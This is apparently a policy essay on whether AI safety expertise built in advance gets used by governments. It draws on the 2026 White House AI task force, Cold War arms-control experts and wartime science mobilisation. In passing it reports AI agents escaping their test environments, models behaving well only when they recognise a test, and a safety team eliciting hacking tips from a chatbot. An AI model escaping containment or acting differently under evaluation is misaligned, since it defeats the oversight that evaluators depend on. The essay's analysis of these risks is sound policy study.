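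Trump said the Force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Kupor told Curi that he would speak first with the energy, manufacturing, security and financial industries, and that the committee would stay in close touch with AI companies. Safety organisations might count as public interest groups, but neither man mentioned them. Ferguson's FTC is investigating METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, over AI agents that escaped their test environments. An investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it makes it harder for METR to act as an informal adviser.

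The White House's AI task force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to do its work. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that it had asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". With a short deadline, the task force turned to an existing panel whose first members Trump had appointed in March. Other experts could offer advice in public, as Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations did in October.

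Officials in a hurry may also prefer remedies they already know. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises bodies that the financial industry runs to regulate itself. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let AI companies set up a similar body for safety and security. Kupor and other officials told Curi that outside audits and direct reports to company boards would have serious consequences under securities law and could rival traditional government oversight.

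Public accounts can't rule out private advice. Curi describes Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, as working behind the scenes for some oversight, while Michael and Sacks worried about slowing companies down. An outside expert whom Bessent or Wiles trusted could have had some influence without appearing on any list.

### Do public alarm and campaign money work faster?

Some campaigners think years of relationship building are unnecessary because frightened voters and political donations win access to policymakers much sooner. The events of 2026 support their claim about speed. In May, when the White House was reportedly considering a working group to oversee tests of powerful models, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, attributed the shift to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). In the autumn, the Super Intelligence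 Force was created 26 days after Coxon's announcement. CSET had needed two years to get its director into the White House, even with Matheny's reputation.

But people who already had access decided much of what followed. At its first meeting, the Force did not discuss new laws or rules (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It gave Michael the job of building a system for labs to warn the government about breaches and similar problems. In December the six companies behind the accord agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, and set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Safety researchers had asked for audits and incident reports for years, so alarm may have brought their ideas, but not the researchers themselves, into government.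 The ideas still took a form much closer to what the companies could accept. In May the Future of Life Institute had welcomed what it saw as an admission that large technology companies could not regulate themselves, but by October the administration was relying mainly on them to do so.

Donating to campaigns helps people get meetings with senior congressional officials. In an experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its supporters, and told a random selection of the offices that these people were campaign donors. Senior officials in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as in the others. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed policy.

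Leading the Future, a political fund opposed to much AI regulation, shows how difficult that second step can be. It began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. By mid-October 2026 it had spent $28.4 million, including $8.2 million against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has also endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The fund received no new donations in the third quarter, and Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. Hashim and Irwin (2026) conclude in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that money cannot overcome voters' wish for regulation. They are not neutral, since their publication's reporting reportedly helped provoke the protests, but pro-safety groups did do well in November's elections.

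Those groups also spent money, including $3 million from the Anthropic-backed Public First to support Scott Wiener, a long-standing advocate of AI safety. Electing a sympathetic politician is slower than causing alarm, but it gives advisers someone to work with for years. Alarm fades sooner, and Leicht expects that once human-level AI arrives, there will be so many wake-up calls that officials will struggle to tell which ones matter. A shock may also come too late for a government to develop the ability to act on it.

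The agreement on auditors has already created a need for expertise, which raising alarm can't provide. The companies have until 31 December to find people qualified to judge their models. METR is already short of staff, and its rule against taking money from labs would keep it from accepting a paid contract.

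## Did the Cold War arms control experts prepare in time, and did it matter?

The companies that agreed in December 2026 to hire safety auditors had only weeks to find them. American experts on nuclear arms control (agreed limits on rival states' weapons), by contrast, had years to prepare before governments were ready to sign an agreement. Their history is probably the best-documented test of whether expertise built early gets used, and whether events would have gone differently without it.

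### From the atomic scientists to a government agency

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb began organising before anyone had used it. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago under James Franck warned the US government of a coming arms race and urged it to demonstrate the bomb before dropping it on Japan. The government ignored the advice. Later that year the scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and what became the Federation of American Scientists, and campaigned against a bill that would have given the armed forces a large role in atomic energy. In August 1946 Congress chose a civilian commission instead.

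The experts had less success abroad. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the Los Alamos laboratory, helped write a plan for putting dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who studied the Baruch Plan in 2021 for lessons about AI, were struck that even hard-headed officials had supported such a radical plan.

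Eleven years of fruitless negotiation followed. According to Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the Americans wanted a working system of controls before any political agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted to ban the bomb first. Meanwhile, the theory developed outside these negotiations. RAND, which began in 1946 as a research project for the US air forces, hired economists and mathematicians to study nuclear war. One of them, Albert Wohlstetter, showed in the 1950s how easily a surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground.

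In 1957 scientists gained two new ways to be heard. Joseph Rotblat and Bertrand Russell started the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met as individuals and could talk more freely than diplomats. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* calls these the first modern meetings of this unofficial kind. That November, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, President Eisenhower set up the President's Science Advisory Committee. Its members included Jerome Wiesner, who had just directed the staff of an official study of civil and missile defence. The study convinced him that no defence could really protect Americans in a nuclear war, and he turned to disarmament.

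The Geneva Conference of Experts, held from 1 July to 21 August 1958, gave scientists their first official part in test ban diplomacy. Eight countries sent delegations, but *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, Scoville's account written for the CIA, describes it as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences ran a study near Cambridge, Massachusetts, that brought physicists together with the strategists. Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked at RAND, and the young political scientist Morton Halperin turned its discussions into a short book, *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). In September 1961, sixteen years after the Franck committee's warning, Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave arms control a permanent government staff.

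### The ideas they had ready

Schelling and Halperin treated arms control as a form of military cooperation between possible enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive and cheaper to prepare for. Unlike disarmament, it did not always require fewer weapons. Many scientists would have preferred disarmament but agreed to support arms control for the time being.

The central idea was stable deterrence, in which neither country can escape retaliation by striking first. Bombers parked on a few airfields make deterrence less stable, because in a crisis each side may fear losing its own and attack early. Missiles in submarines are much harder to destroy, so their owner can afford to wait. A country may therefore be safer if its enemy's weapons are also safe from attack, a conclusion that most senior American officers found odd.

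The same reasoning made missile defence look dangerous. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack with all of them would leave the victim with 100. A system that can shoot down 100 missiles would do little for the victim, since 900 would still get through. But if the attacker had the system, it could stop everything the victim fired back. A modest defence is therefore most useful to whoever attacks first, and the other side will probably build more missiles to overcome it.

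Any agreement also needed verification, a way to check that the other side was complying. Catching most violations may be enough to deter them, but someone has to decide how many missed violations are acceptable. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (comprehensive test ban treaty), observe that governments kept giving this political decision to technical experts.

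Governments later needed expertise of this kind on at least three occasions, and the lead times were very different:

| Problem | Groundwork | Focused work | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting underground nuclear tests | A small academic field | From 1958–59 | Adequate by the late 1960s, about ten years later and too late for the 1963 treaty |
| Limiting missile defences | Theory of deterrence, from 1946 | From about 1960 | Treaty in 1972, about 12 years later |
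| Securing Soviet nuclear weapons | Foundation grants, from 1983 | Autumn 1991 | Law in December 1991, within about four months |

### Test-ban seismology

Nuclear tests in the air or the sea are fairly easy to notice, because they release radioactive debris or make sounds that carry a long way. A deep underground test may leave only seismic waves, and thousands of earthquakes produce similar ones every year. In 1958 the experts in Geneva had data from a single contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test the previous September. (One kiloton is the force of 1,000 tons of TNT.)

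The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the first movement of the ground. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground should first move up at every distant station, whereas an earthquake makes it first move down at some of them. At their conference, the experts adopted a British proposal for 160 to 170 land stations, which they thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of some of the remaining events.

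The agreement soon broke down. In January 1959 American negotiators reported that new tests had raised the limit from five kilotons to about twenty, because background noise often hid the first movement. Albert Latter of RAND then calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity might produce a signal 300 times weaker. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, asked the Panel on Seismic Improvement, under Lloyd Berkner, what could be done. On 16 March the panel recommended ten times as many seismometers at each station and a large research programme. American seismology had been receiving about $0.7 million a year in national support, and the panel suggested about $18 million. It also wanted new instruments in the world's existing stations within a year, even if the United States had to act alone.

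The government found the money. Project Vela, which the Defense Department's research agency started in 1959, paid for a worldwide network of about 125 standard stations. But the new instruments weren't ready when American, British and Soviet scientists met again that November to go over the disputed data. Barth used the verbatim records to show how they fell out. They had the same five explosions to work from, and each side drew a line relating an explosion's force in kilotons, Y, to its seismic magnitude, M:

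- American scientists: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet scientists: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

For one kiloton, log Y is zero, so the Americans expected a magnitude of 3.65 and the Soviets 4.2. Small earthquakes are far more common than large ones, so the Americans thought a monitoring system would have to pick out a one-kiloton test from 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviets eventually put the number at 3,000. Every scientist's position matched his country's, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about the test ban. Hans Bethe, who wanted a ban, helped Latter defend the cavity theory. Barth found no sign that either side was insincere, and the data were uncertain enough for honest people to read them in ways that suited their government.

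The Americans were much too pessimistic about telling earthquakes from explosions. In 1959 the Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that the Soviet Union and China would have 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales later put the true number at about zero. Research under Vela corrected some of these errors within three years. By 1962 the estimate of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 had fallen from 100 a year to about 40. American negotiators had once asked for twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory. By the end of 1962 they would have accepted eight to ten, but Khrushchev offered two or three.

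In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain settled for the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which did not ban underground tests. Those were the only tests that required seismology to detect, so seismology research contributed very little to the treaty, and the three governments would probably have signed the same one without it.

Starting the research ten years earlier would have improved the odds of a full test ban, though probably not enough to make one likely. The method that eventually distinguished explosions from earthquakes compares waves that travel along the earth's surface with waves that travel through its interior. When the interior waves are the same size, an earthquake's surface waves are usually five to ten times stronger than an explosion's. Seismologists published this for nuclear tests from 1963 onwards, but people who studied quarry blasts had known some of it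 for years. A well-funded programme in the early 1950s could have found much of it from quarries and earthquakes alone. Better seismology would have taken away the opponents' strongest technical argument. But Khrushchev regarded inspections as a cover for espionage, and Richards and Zavales doubt that Congress would have accepted a full ban even if he had agreed on how many to allow.

Much of the benefit came later. Countries set off more than 1,500 underground explosions over the next three decades, and researchers in the field Vela had created tracked them. When talks on a comprehensive ban resumed in 1994, negotiators had a mature science to draw on. Countries signed the resulting treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

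### The path to the ABM Treaty

In 1992, Emanuel Adler made the strongest case for the experts' influence. He argued that American experts first worked out the theory of arms control among themselves, that the US government then chose it as the basis for negotiation, and that it spread to the Soviet Union before both countries wrote it into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. He compares this process to evolution because many ideas compete and political leaders select a few. The experts' rivals included campaigners for total disarmament and strategists who thought a nuclear war could be won.

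Wiesner carried the theory into government when he became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, came to believe that a large missile defense would only provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. The Soviets took longer to persuade. American scientists made the case at a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964 but did not convince their Soviet colleagues. In June 1967 McNamara tried again with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who thought it absurd to object to a weapon that defended people. Formal talks opened in 1969, and Gerard Smith, director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American side. The resulting treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to stop a large attack.

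Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* covers the Soviet side through contacts between scientists, physicians and peace campaigners from Khrushchev's time to Yeltsin's. He argues that these contacts mattered because, although outsiders found it hard to reach anyone with power in the Soviet system, few people could obstruct an idea once a leader had accepted it. This would help explain why years of apparently useless conversation could suddenly affect policy.

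The treaty has simpler explanations. The Soviet Union had reason to fear American technology, and in 1969 the Senate narrowly agreed to deploy a defence system that Soviet negotiators wanted to stop. Missile defences were expensive and didn't work well. President Nixon wanted an agreement, and many Americans had protested against plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Structural realists, the political scientists Adler was arguing against, would expect the balance of power to produce such bargains without much help from theorists.

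Cost and poor performance would probably have kept missile defences small for some years even if the arms control community had never existed. A treaty forbidding large defences is harder to explain without that community. Most leaders would not conclude on their own that defending their cities could make war more likely, as Kosygin's reaction shows, and somebody had to spend years explaining the idea. But the experts got only part of what they wanted. The 1972 agreements did not restrict missiles with several warheads, although by the community's own reasoning such missiles made a first strike more tempting. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002.

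### The Nunn-Lugar programme

In August 1991 a failed coup in Moscow raised the possibility that the Soviet Union would break up with some 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin proposed using defence money to help secure the weapons and to provide humanitarian aid. Congress was hostile to foreign aid, the White House gave little support, and the two men withdrew the proposal on 13 November.

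Six days later David Hamburg, president of the philanthropic Carnegie Corporation, brought three researchers to meet Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar. One of the researchers, Ashton Carter of Harvard, presented a new study of how Soviet control over the weapons could fail, then stayed to draft a bill with the senators' staff. On 21 November he repeated the briefing to sixteen senators over breakfast. The Senate approved the plan by 86 votes to 8 before the end of the month, and President Bush signed it on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union dissolved.

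The study took about three months, but the relationships behind it were much older. Carnegie had funded work on avoiding nuclear war since 1983, and in 1989 the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution $5 million over five years, which paid for some of the thinking behind the plan. According to *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy*, Nunn and Lugar already belonged to a Carnegie group on the spread of nuclear weapons. When Ashton Carter brought bad news, the senators already knew his colleagues and had reason to trust them.

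Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, asked what would have happened without the foundations. Nunn and his staff had been worried about Soviet weapons for some time, so Soskis thinks they might have passed a similar bill anyway, but almost certainly more slowly. Several of his sources treat the failed November proposal as a sort of control, because it had no Harvard study behind it and the bill that passed did. The comparison is weaker than it looks because, between the two attempts, Lugar also joined as a sponsor, the senators narrowed the plan to focus on weapons, and Soviet specialists came to Washington to ask for help in person. One dissertation that Soskis summarises gives those visitors most of the credit for the sense of urgency. Many of the other accounts come from Carnegie or from people it funded.

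Even so, a delay of a few months could have mattered a great deal. Congress was about to go home for the year, and by January one nuclear-armed state had become four. The Cato Institute's *Nunn-Lugar Act*, though highly critical of the programme, accepts that even firm opponents of foreign aid saw the value of the emergency effort. By 2009 the programme had helped to eliminate 7,514 warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles. The experts were also useful after the vote, since under President Clinton Ashton Carter ran the programme at the Pentagon and William Perry of Stanford, another of the three researchers, became defense secretary.

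### Leaders, a crisis and the public

Most historians of the 1963 treaty give much of the credit to events that no expert planned. Barth says the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 moved both sides to make a serious effort, and Richards and Zavales say it made them more flexible. Eisenhower, Kennedy, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, all seem to have wanted a test ban anyway. They also faced public anger over radioactive fallout, which had been growing since an American test in 1954 contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. In 1962 scientists warned that radioactive iodine might be reaching dangerous levels in milk. Jeffrey Knopf, who wrote a book about how protest affected American arms control policy, argued that public pressure had helped push presidents into negotiations. Two decades later, in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear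 War* (Knopf 2018), he looked for more indirect effects.

These explanations account for the treaty's timing better than for its contents. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial ban on 27 August 1962, two months before the crisis, and the Soviet Union had rejected it. When Khrushchev changed his mind the following July, negotiators went back to that draft and finished a nearly identical treaty in ten days. The crisis also led the American and Soviet governments to reconsider sealed automatic seismic stations, which three American and three Soviet scientists had suggested at a Pugwash conference in London. The governments could not agree on how many to install, but the scientists' suggestion gave them a specific proposal to negotiate over.

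There is a similar dispute over what ended the Cold War. Many observers credit President Reagan's hard line and consider the activists' influence negligible. Abrams (2001) dismisses this view as "conservative mythology" in *Unarmed Forces*, a sympathetic review of Evangelista's book. Three physicists who took part in talks with Soviet colleagues in the 1980s give their own account in Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*. People who spent years on such meetings have reason to think well of them. It is safer to credit the experts with specific proposals, such as the limits on missile defence, than with ending the Cold War.

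### How the community shrank

The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, closed in April 1999 after Republicans in Congress pressed for a merger of the foreign policy agencies. Its work and much of its staff's knowledge moved to the State Department, but the president lost an adviser whose only job was to make the case for arms control.

Private funding shrank next. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation announced that it would stop funding nuclear work, with its last grants ending in 2023. Politico reported that MacArthur had been providing 40% to 55% of non-government money for nuclear policy worldwide. Few other foundations could replace that money, and the withdrawal came at a bad time. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, China was enlarging its arsenal, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026.

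AI safety may be just as vulnerable to a funder losing interest, because it depends so heavily on Coefficient Giving. Experts who wait decades for a chance to be useful need funding throughout, and losing it can undo a generation's work in a few years.

### Comparisons with AI

Matthijs Maas drew on this history in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). He concluded that rivalry between states doesn't rule out agreements, and that organised communities of experts can help bring them about. But he thought promises to keep a human in control were largely inadequate to ensure safety in use, because complex military systems sometimes fail in ways their operators can't foresee or stop.

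The quarrel of 1959 has a likely counterpart in AI, because tests of whether a model is safe also give uncertain results. If honest seismologists divided along national lines, honest AI researchers could easily divide by employer.

An important difference is that the American and Soviet governments controlled the weapons, the laboratories and most of the data, whereas private companies develop the leading AI models. An agreement between the two governments therefore covered nearly everything that mattered. A government that wanted to negotiate about AI would first need to learn what its own companies were doing, and would then have to make them comply with any agreement.

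AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons did. The theory Schelling and Halperin published in 1961 still applied in 1972 because missiles and submarines had improved but were still the same kinds of weapons. AI labs replace their best models within months. A verification method that took ten years to develop, as seismology did, might check for the wrong thing by the time it was ready.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker was fairly optimistic about checking compliance when AI development needs thousands of specialised chips. He thought that, with the right preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. Researchers need to develop affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing a company's secrets. Governments need to set up an incomplete inspection system early, with legal powers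 to close the gaps quickly once they have the will.

Baker's conclusion depends on the chips. Instruments on other continents can detect an underground nuclear explosion, but a training run sends out no such signal. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use, but an inspector who finds one still has to establish what it is being used for. Better algorithms may also reduce the number of chips that a dangerous model requires. Anyone with access to a finished model can copy it, which nobody can do with a warhead.

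The lab employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were asking for tools of this kind, and if those tools take as long to develop as seismology did, the request came very late. The negotiators of 1963 dealt with a similar delay by banning only the tests they could already detect. A first agreement on AI could do the same by starting with the largest data centres, but a partial ban carries a risk. After the 1963 treaty, weapons development moved underground and continued for another thirty years.

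## Can expertise be mobilised quickly once a crisis begins?

Seismologists took about ten years to learn to monitor underground nuclear tests, but wartime scientists have sometimes produced useful results within weeks. The Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in November 1940 with about 20 scientists, and in January they were testing radar sets from the roof. Cases like this are the best argument against preparing early. Once people can see a danger, they leave their jobs to work on it, governments fund the work, and it is clearer which skills the problem requires. There seems little sense in spending a decade training specialists for a crisis that may take another form or never come.

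How far the cases support this argument depends on what each effort could build on:

| Effort | Start | People | First useful result | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US wartime research agency | June 1940 | 8, rising to 1,500, plus tens of thousands under contract | Radar sets on test in 7 months | Strong university and company laboratories |
| MIT Radiation Laboratory | November 1940 | About 20, rising to nearly 4,000 | Same radar sets, in 2 months | Radio science, early military radar, a British microwave device |
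| Atomic bomb | October 1941 | A few research teams, rising to about 125,000 people | Chain reaction in 14 months, bomb in 45 | The discovery of fission and two years of small studies |
| Bletchley Park | September 1939 | About 200, rising to about 9,000 | Wartime Enigma messages in under 5 months | A codebreaking agency and seven years of Polish work |
| Moderna's Covid vaccine | January 2020 | About 830 staff, rising to 1,300 | First injections in 9 weeks, proof of success in 10 months | Long research on mRNA and coronaviruses |
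| US Covid test | January 2020 | A small team in an agency of over 10,000 | About 10 days in one laboratory, 7 weeks nationally | A standard method and many expert laboratories |

### How American science went to war

On 12 June 1940, as France was falling, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists start work on weapons. Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee fifteen days later, and in 1941 he made it part of a larger agency under Bush, the Office of Scientific Research and Development. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the programme's annual budget rose from $6.2 million to $142.5 million in two years. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, its research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. This is strong evidence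 that most of a scientific field can change direction within sixteen months.

Bush's staff removed many of the usual delays. In the summer of 1940 they surveyed universities about their laboratories, researchers and current projects, and compiled a list, nicknamed "the Bible", that they used throughout the war. They could review a project within a week and send a letter of intent, so researchers usually began work weeks or months before anyone signed a contract. However, several companies refused to sign until the NDRC gave them first rights to patent their inventions.

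OSRD mostly applied existing science. James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of Bush's deputies, wrote that in wartime "the basic knowledge at hand had to be turned to good account". The radar scientists already knew how radio waves travel and reflect. They also had the cavity magnetron, a powerful source of microwaves that a British mission had brought over that autumn. Gross and Sampat (2021) conclude in *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* that basic research should be done before a crisis.

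The agency supported two approaches to making penicillin in the same years, which allows a rough comparison. One was to produce the natural drug in quantity. Researchers at Oxford had purified it before the United States joined the effort, so the main problem was growing enough mould. By June 1944 American companies were producing 117.5 billion units a month, and a year later the monthly figure was nearly 650 billion. The other approach was to make penicillin artificially. Nine companies, two universities and a government department worked on this, and some scientists promised results in months. But nobody knew the molecule's structure at the start, and the programme closed without success. A chemist at MIT eventually synthesised penicillin in 1957.

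The malaria programme also depended on earlier work. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds and developed chloroquine, which became a very important treatment but came too late for the war. American soldiers instead took atabrine, which German chemists had developed years before. Wartime researchers showed that it was safe and effective, and General MacArthur then more or less ordered his troops to use it.

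The Manhattan Project, which people who call for rapid mobilisation usually cite, was one of the slower efforts. Physicists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and a government committee began studying it the following year. The leaders of the National Defense Research Committee disagreed about whether fission had any military use, so they asked a separate group of physicists, who recommended a much stronger effort but expected it to take years. In October 1941, Roosevelt told Vannevar Bush, the head of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), to go ahead. Nobody knew which way of producing fuel for an atomic bomb would work, so OSRD pursued five at once. The team in Chicago achieved a controlled chain reaction in December 1942, but its reactor would have needed 70,000 years to make enough plutonium for a bomb.

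The Army took over the research in May 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945. Even with almost unlimited money and many of the world's best physicists, the project didn't produce a working bomb until two months after the surrender of Germany, whose own nuclear research had been the main reason for hurrying.

### What Bletchley Park inherited

Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park began reading German Enigma messages within months of the start of the war. They owed much of this speed to Poland. In 1929 the Polish cipher bureau ran a secret course for mathematics students in Poznań, and in December 1932 one of those students, Marian Rejewski, worked out the wiring of the German army's machine, with help from documents a spy had sold to France. The Poles read many German messages until late 1938, when the Germans made Enigma too complex for the bureau's resources. In July 1939, five weeks before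 the invasion of Poland, they showed their methods to the British and French.

The British expert Dilly Knox had been stuck on how the keyboard was connected to the rest of the Enigma machine. Rejewski had guessed years earlier that the connections ran in alphabetical order. Without Rejewski's answer, Knox's colleagues might have learned this later from a captured machine, but they would have lost valuable time at the start of the war.

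Bletchley had also prepared a reserve. In the late 1930s its head, Alastair Denniston, asked contacts at universities to suggest "men of the professor type" who could join if war came. Some, including Alan Turing, attended short courses in advance, and Turing reported for duty the day after Britain declared war. The reserve cost little to maintain because its members kept their ordinary jobs.

Most of the growth from 200 people to 9,000 came later, and the new staff were largely clerks, machine operators and translators, about three quarters of them women. Their work was skilled and exhausting, but they could learn it in weeks because a small group had already worked out what needed doing. This kind of expansion depends on having such a group first.

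### Covid vaccines and Covid tests

Moderna, an American company founded in 2010, had never sold a product when Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Within days, Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on a vaccine design. The vaccine used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to get the body to produce the virus's spike protein and learn to recognise it.

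Researchers had solved the two hardest parts of this design years before. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter RNA so that it did not provoke a harmful immune reaction. In 2017 scientists studying MERS, a related disease, published two small changes that hold the spike in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. Moderna and the health institutes had also been planning a rehearsal with another virus. The first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March, and trials took up most of the time before its approval in December.

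The government also supported vaccine development well. In May 2020 it announced Operation Warp Speed, which backed several vaccines at once and paid for factories before anyone knew which vaccines would work. But the government had no similar programme for tests, treatments, contact tracing or keeping schools safe (Gross and Sampat, 2023, *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects*). Nobody had OSRD's job of listing the urgent questions and finding researchers to answer them.

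Testing went badly even though the United States had plenty of expertise. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed a test quickly and used it to confirm the country's first case on 20 January. In early February it sent kits to state and local laboratories, most of which found the kits unreliable. Contamination at the CDC had spoiled one component, and another had a design flaw. Many university and commercial laboratories could have made their own tests, but emergency rules required them to get permission from the Food and Drug Administration first. The agency did not relax this requirement until 29 February.

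South Korean officials met private companies on 27 January and approved the first commercial test eight days later, using emergency powers adopted after the 2015 MERS outbreak. Health officials had also rehearsed their response to an unknown coronavirus in December 2019. By early March the country had tested more than 100,000 people, far more than the United States. American virologists were just as able as Korean ones, but they had to wait for permission, which Korean law allowed officials to grant quickly.

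### Does AI safety meet the conditions?

Like the research on epistemic communities, these cases favour successes, so they probably make mobilisation look easier than it is. Gross and Sampat say economists still need to examine failed programmes and how quickly different fields can change direction. They also warn that much of what we know about OSRD comes from people who ran it. Still, the successful cases have several things in common, and AI safety has only some of them.

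All of them could draw on many people with closely related skills. AI safety can too, since machine learning researchers, software engineers and security specialists far outnumber the people now working on it, and some could be useful within months. But most of the physicists in 1940 worked for universities, which were willing to lend them, whereas many frontier AI experts work for the labs that an emergency team would have to check. Governments would need to persuade or compel those labs to release them.

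It also helps if everyone agrees on the goal. Bush judged projects by whether they would help win the current war, so he preferred the atomic bomb to advanced rockets. No such test would settle arguments about AI, because companies and governments disagree about whether progress should slow down. They could more easily agree on a narrower task, such as finding out whether a particular model can help someone make a biological weapon.

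Quick feedback lets newcomers learn from their mistakes. A radar operator can see whether an aircraft appears on the screen, and a codebreaker can see whether the decrypted text is in German. Some safety work also gives quick feedback. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how a team at the UK AI Security Institute got OpenAI's newest chatbot to provide hacking tips after about six hours. If OpenAI changes its safeguards, the team can try again and soon know whether the change helped. Alignment researchers find it harder to tell whether their work has helped, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Their problem may be closer to synthesising penicillin, which many capable people worked hard on without understanding the molecule well enough.

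AI companies and governments could probably find the money. Authority would be harder to secure, because evaluators mostly depend on companies' consent, whereas Vannevar Bush could go directly to the president. The crisis also has to last long enough for the work to be useful. The NDRC began eighteen months before Pearl Harbor, and the war continued for more than three years after the attack. If AI compresses decades of progress into a few years, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, even a mobilisation as fast as the Radiation Laboratory's might produce its best work after the main decisions have been made.

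### Britain's experiment

The closest test within AI began in Britain in 2023. In April the government announced a taskforce on advanced AI, which it had modelled on its Covid vaccine unit, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to let the taskforce test their models before release. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became its chair in June. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *First progress report* (2023), when he started, the department that housed the taskforce employed about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join.

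Hogarth measured progress by adding up the years that the team's researchers had spent on frontier AI:

| Time since June 2023 | Research team | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 person with 3 years' experience | Advise ministers |
| 11 weeks | 50 years' combined experience | Plan tests with outside partners |
| 18 weeks | 150 years | Prepare demonstrations for a world summit |
| Almost 8 months | 23 technical researchers with 168 years | Begin testing unreleased models |
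| Nearly a year | More than 30 technical researchers | Publish test results and release its testing software |

The recruits came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and safety organisations such as Redwood Research. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce's *Second progress report* (2023), attracting them was the hardest part of the job because the government could not match what companies paid, so it appealed to their sense of purpose. Growth then slowed. In the *Third progress report*, Hogarth (2024) put the team's total experience only 18 years higher than three months before, and two prominent early members had moved on to other work.

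Six months after Hogarth's arrival, the team had shown governments some of the risks, and leading companies had agreed at the summit to work with governments on testing. The team had also become a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. But it did not announce that it had begun testing unreleased models until February 2024. According to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, it had evaluated 16 models by November, about seventeen months after the team began. It had tested at least three of them before release and had run several joint exercises with its American counterpart. TIME nevertheless judged that the institute had not yet shown that its tests made AI systems safer.

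This was very fast for a new government body, and it is evidence that expertise can be mobilised quickly. However, the government hired expertise that others had already developed. Even if all 23 researchers had been there from the first day, they could have gained only about 15 of their combined 168 years of experience during those eight months. The institute's partners were just as important. ARC Evals, which later became METR, had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Apollo Research was studying deception. Both were young non-profits of the kind that supporters of capacity building had wanted. If the government had started in 2018, it would have found far fewer people to hire and almost nobody who had tested large models for dangerous abilities.

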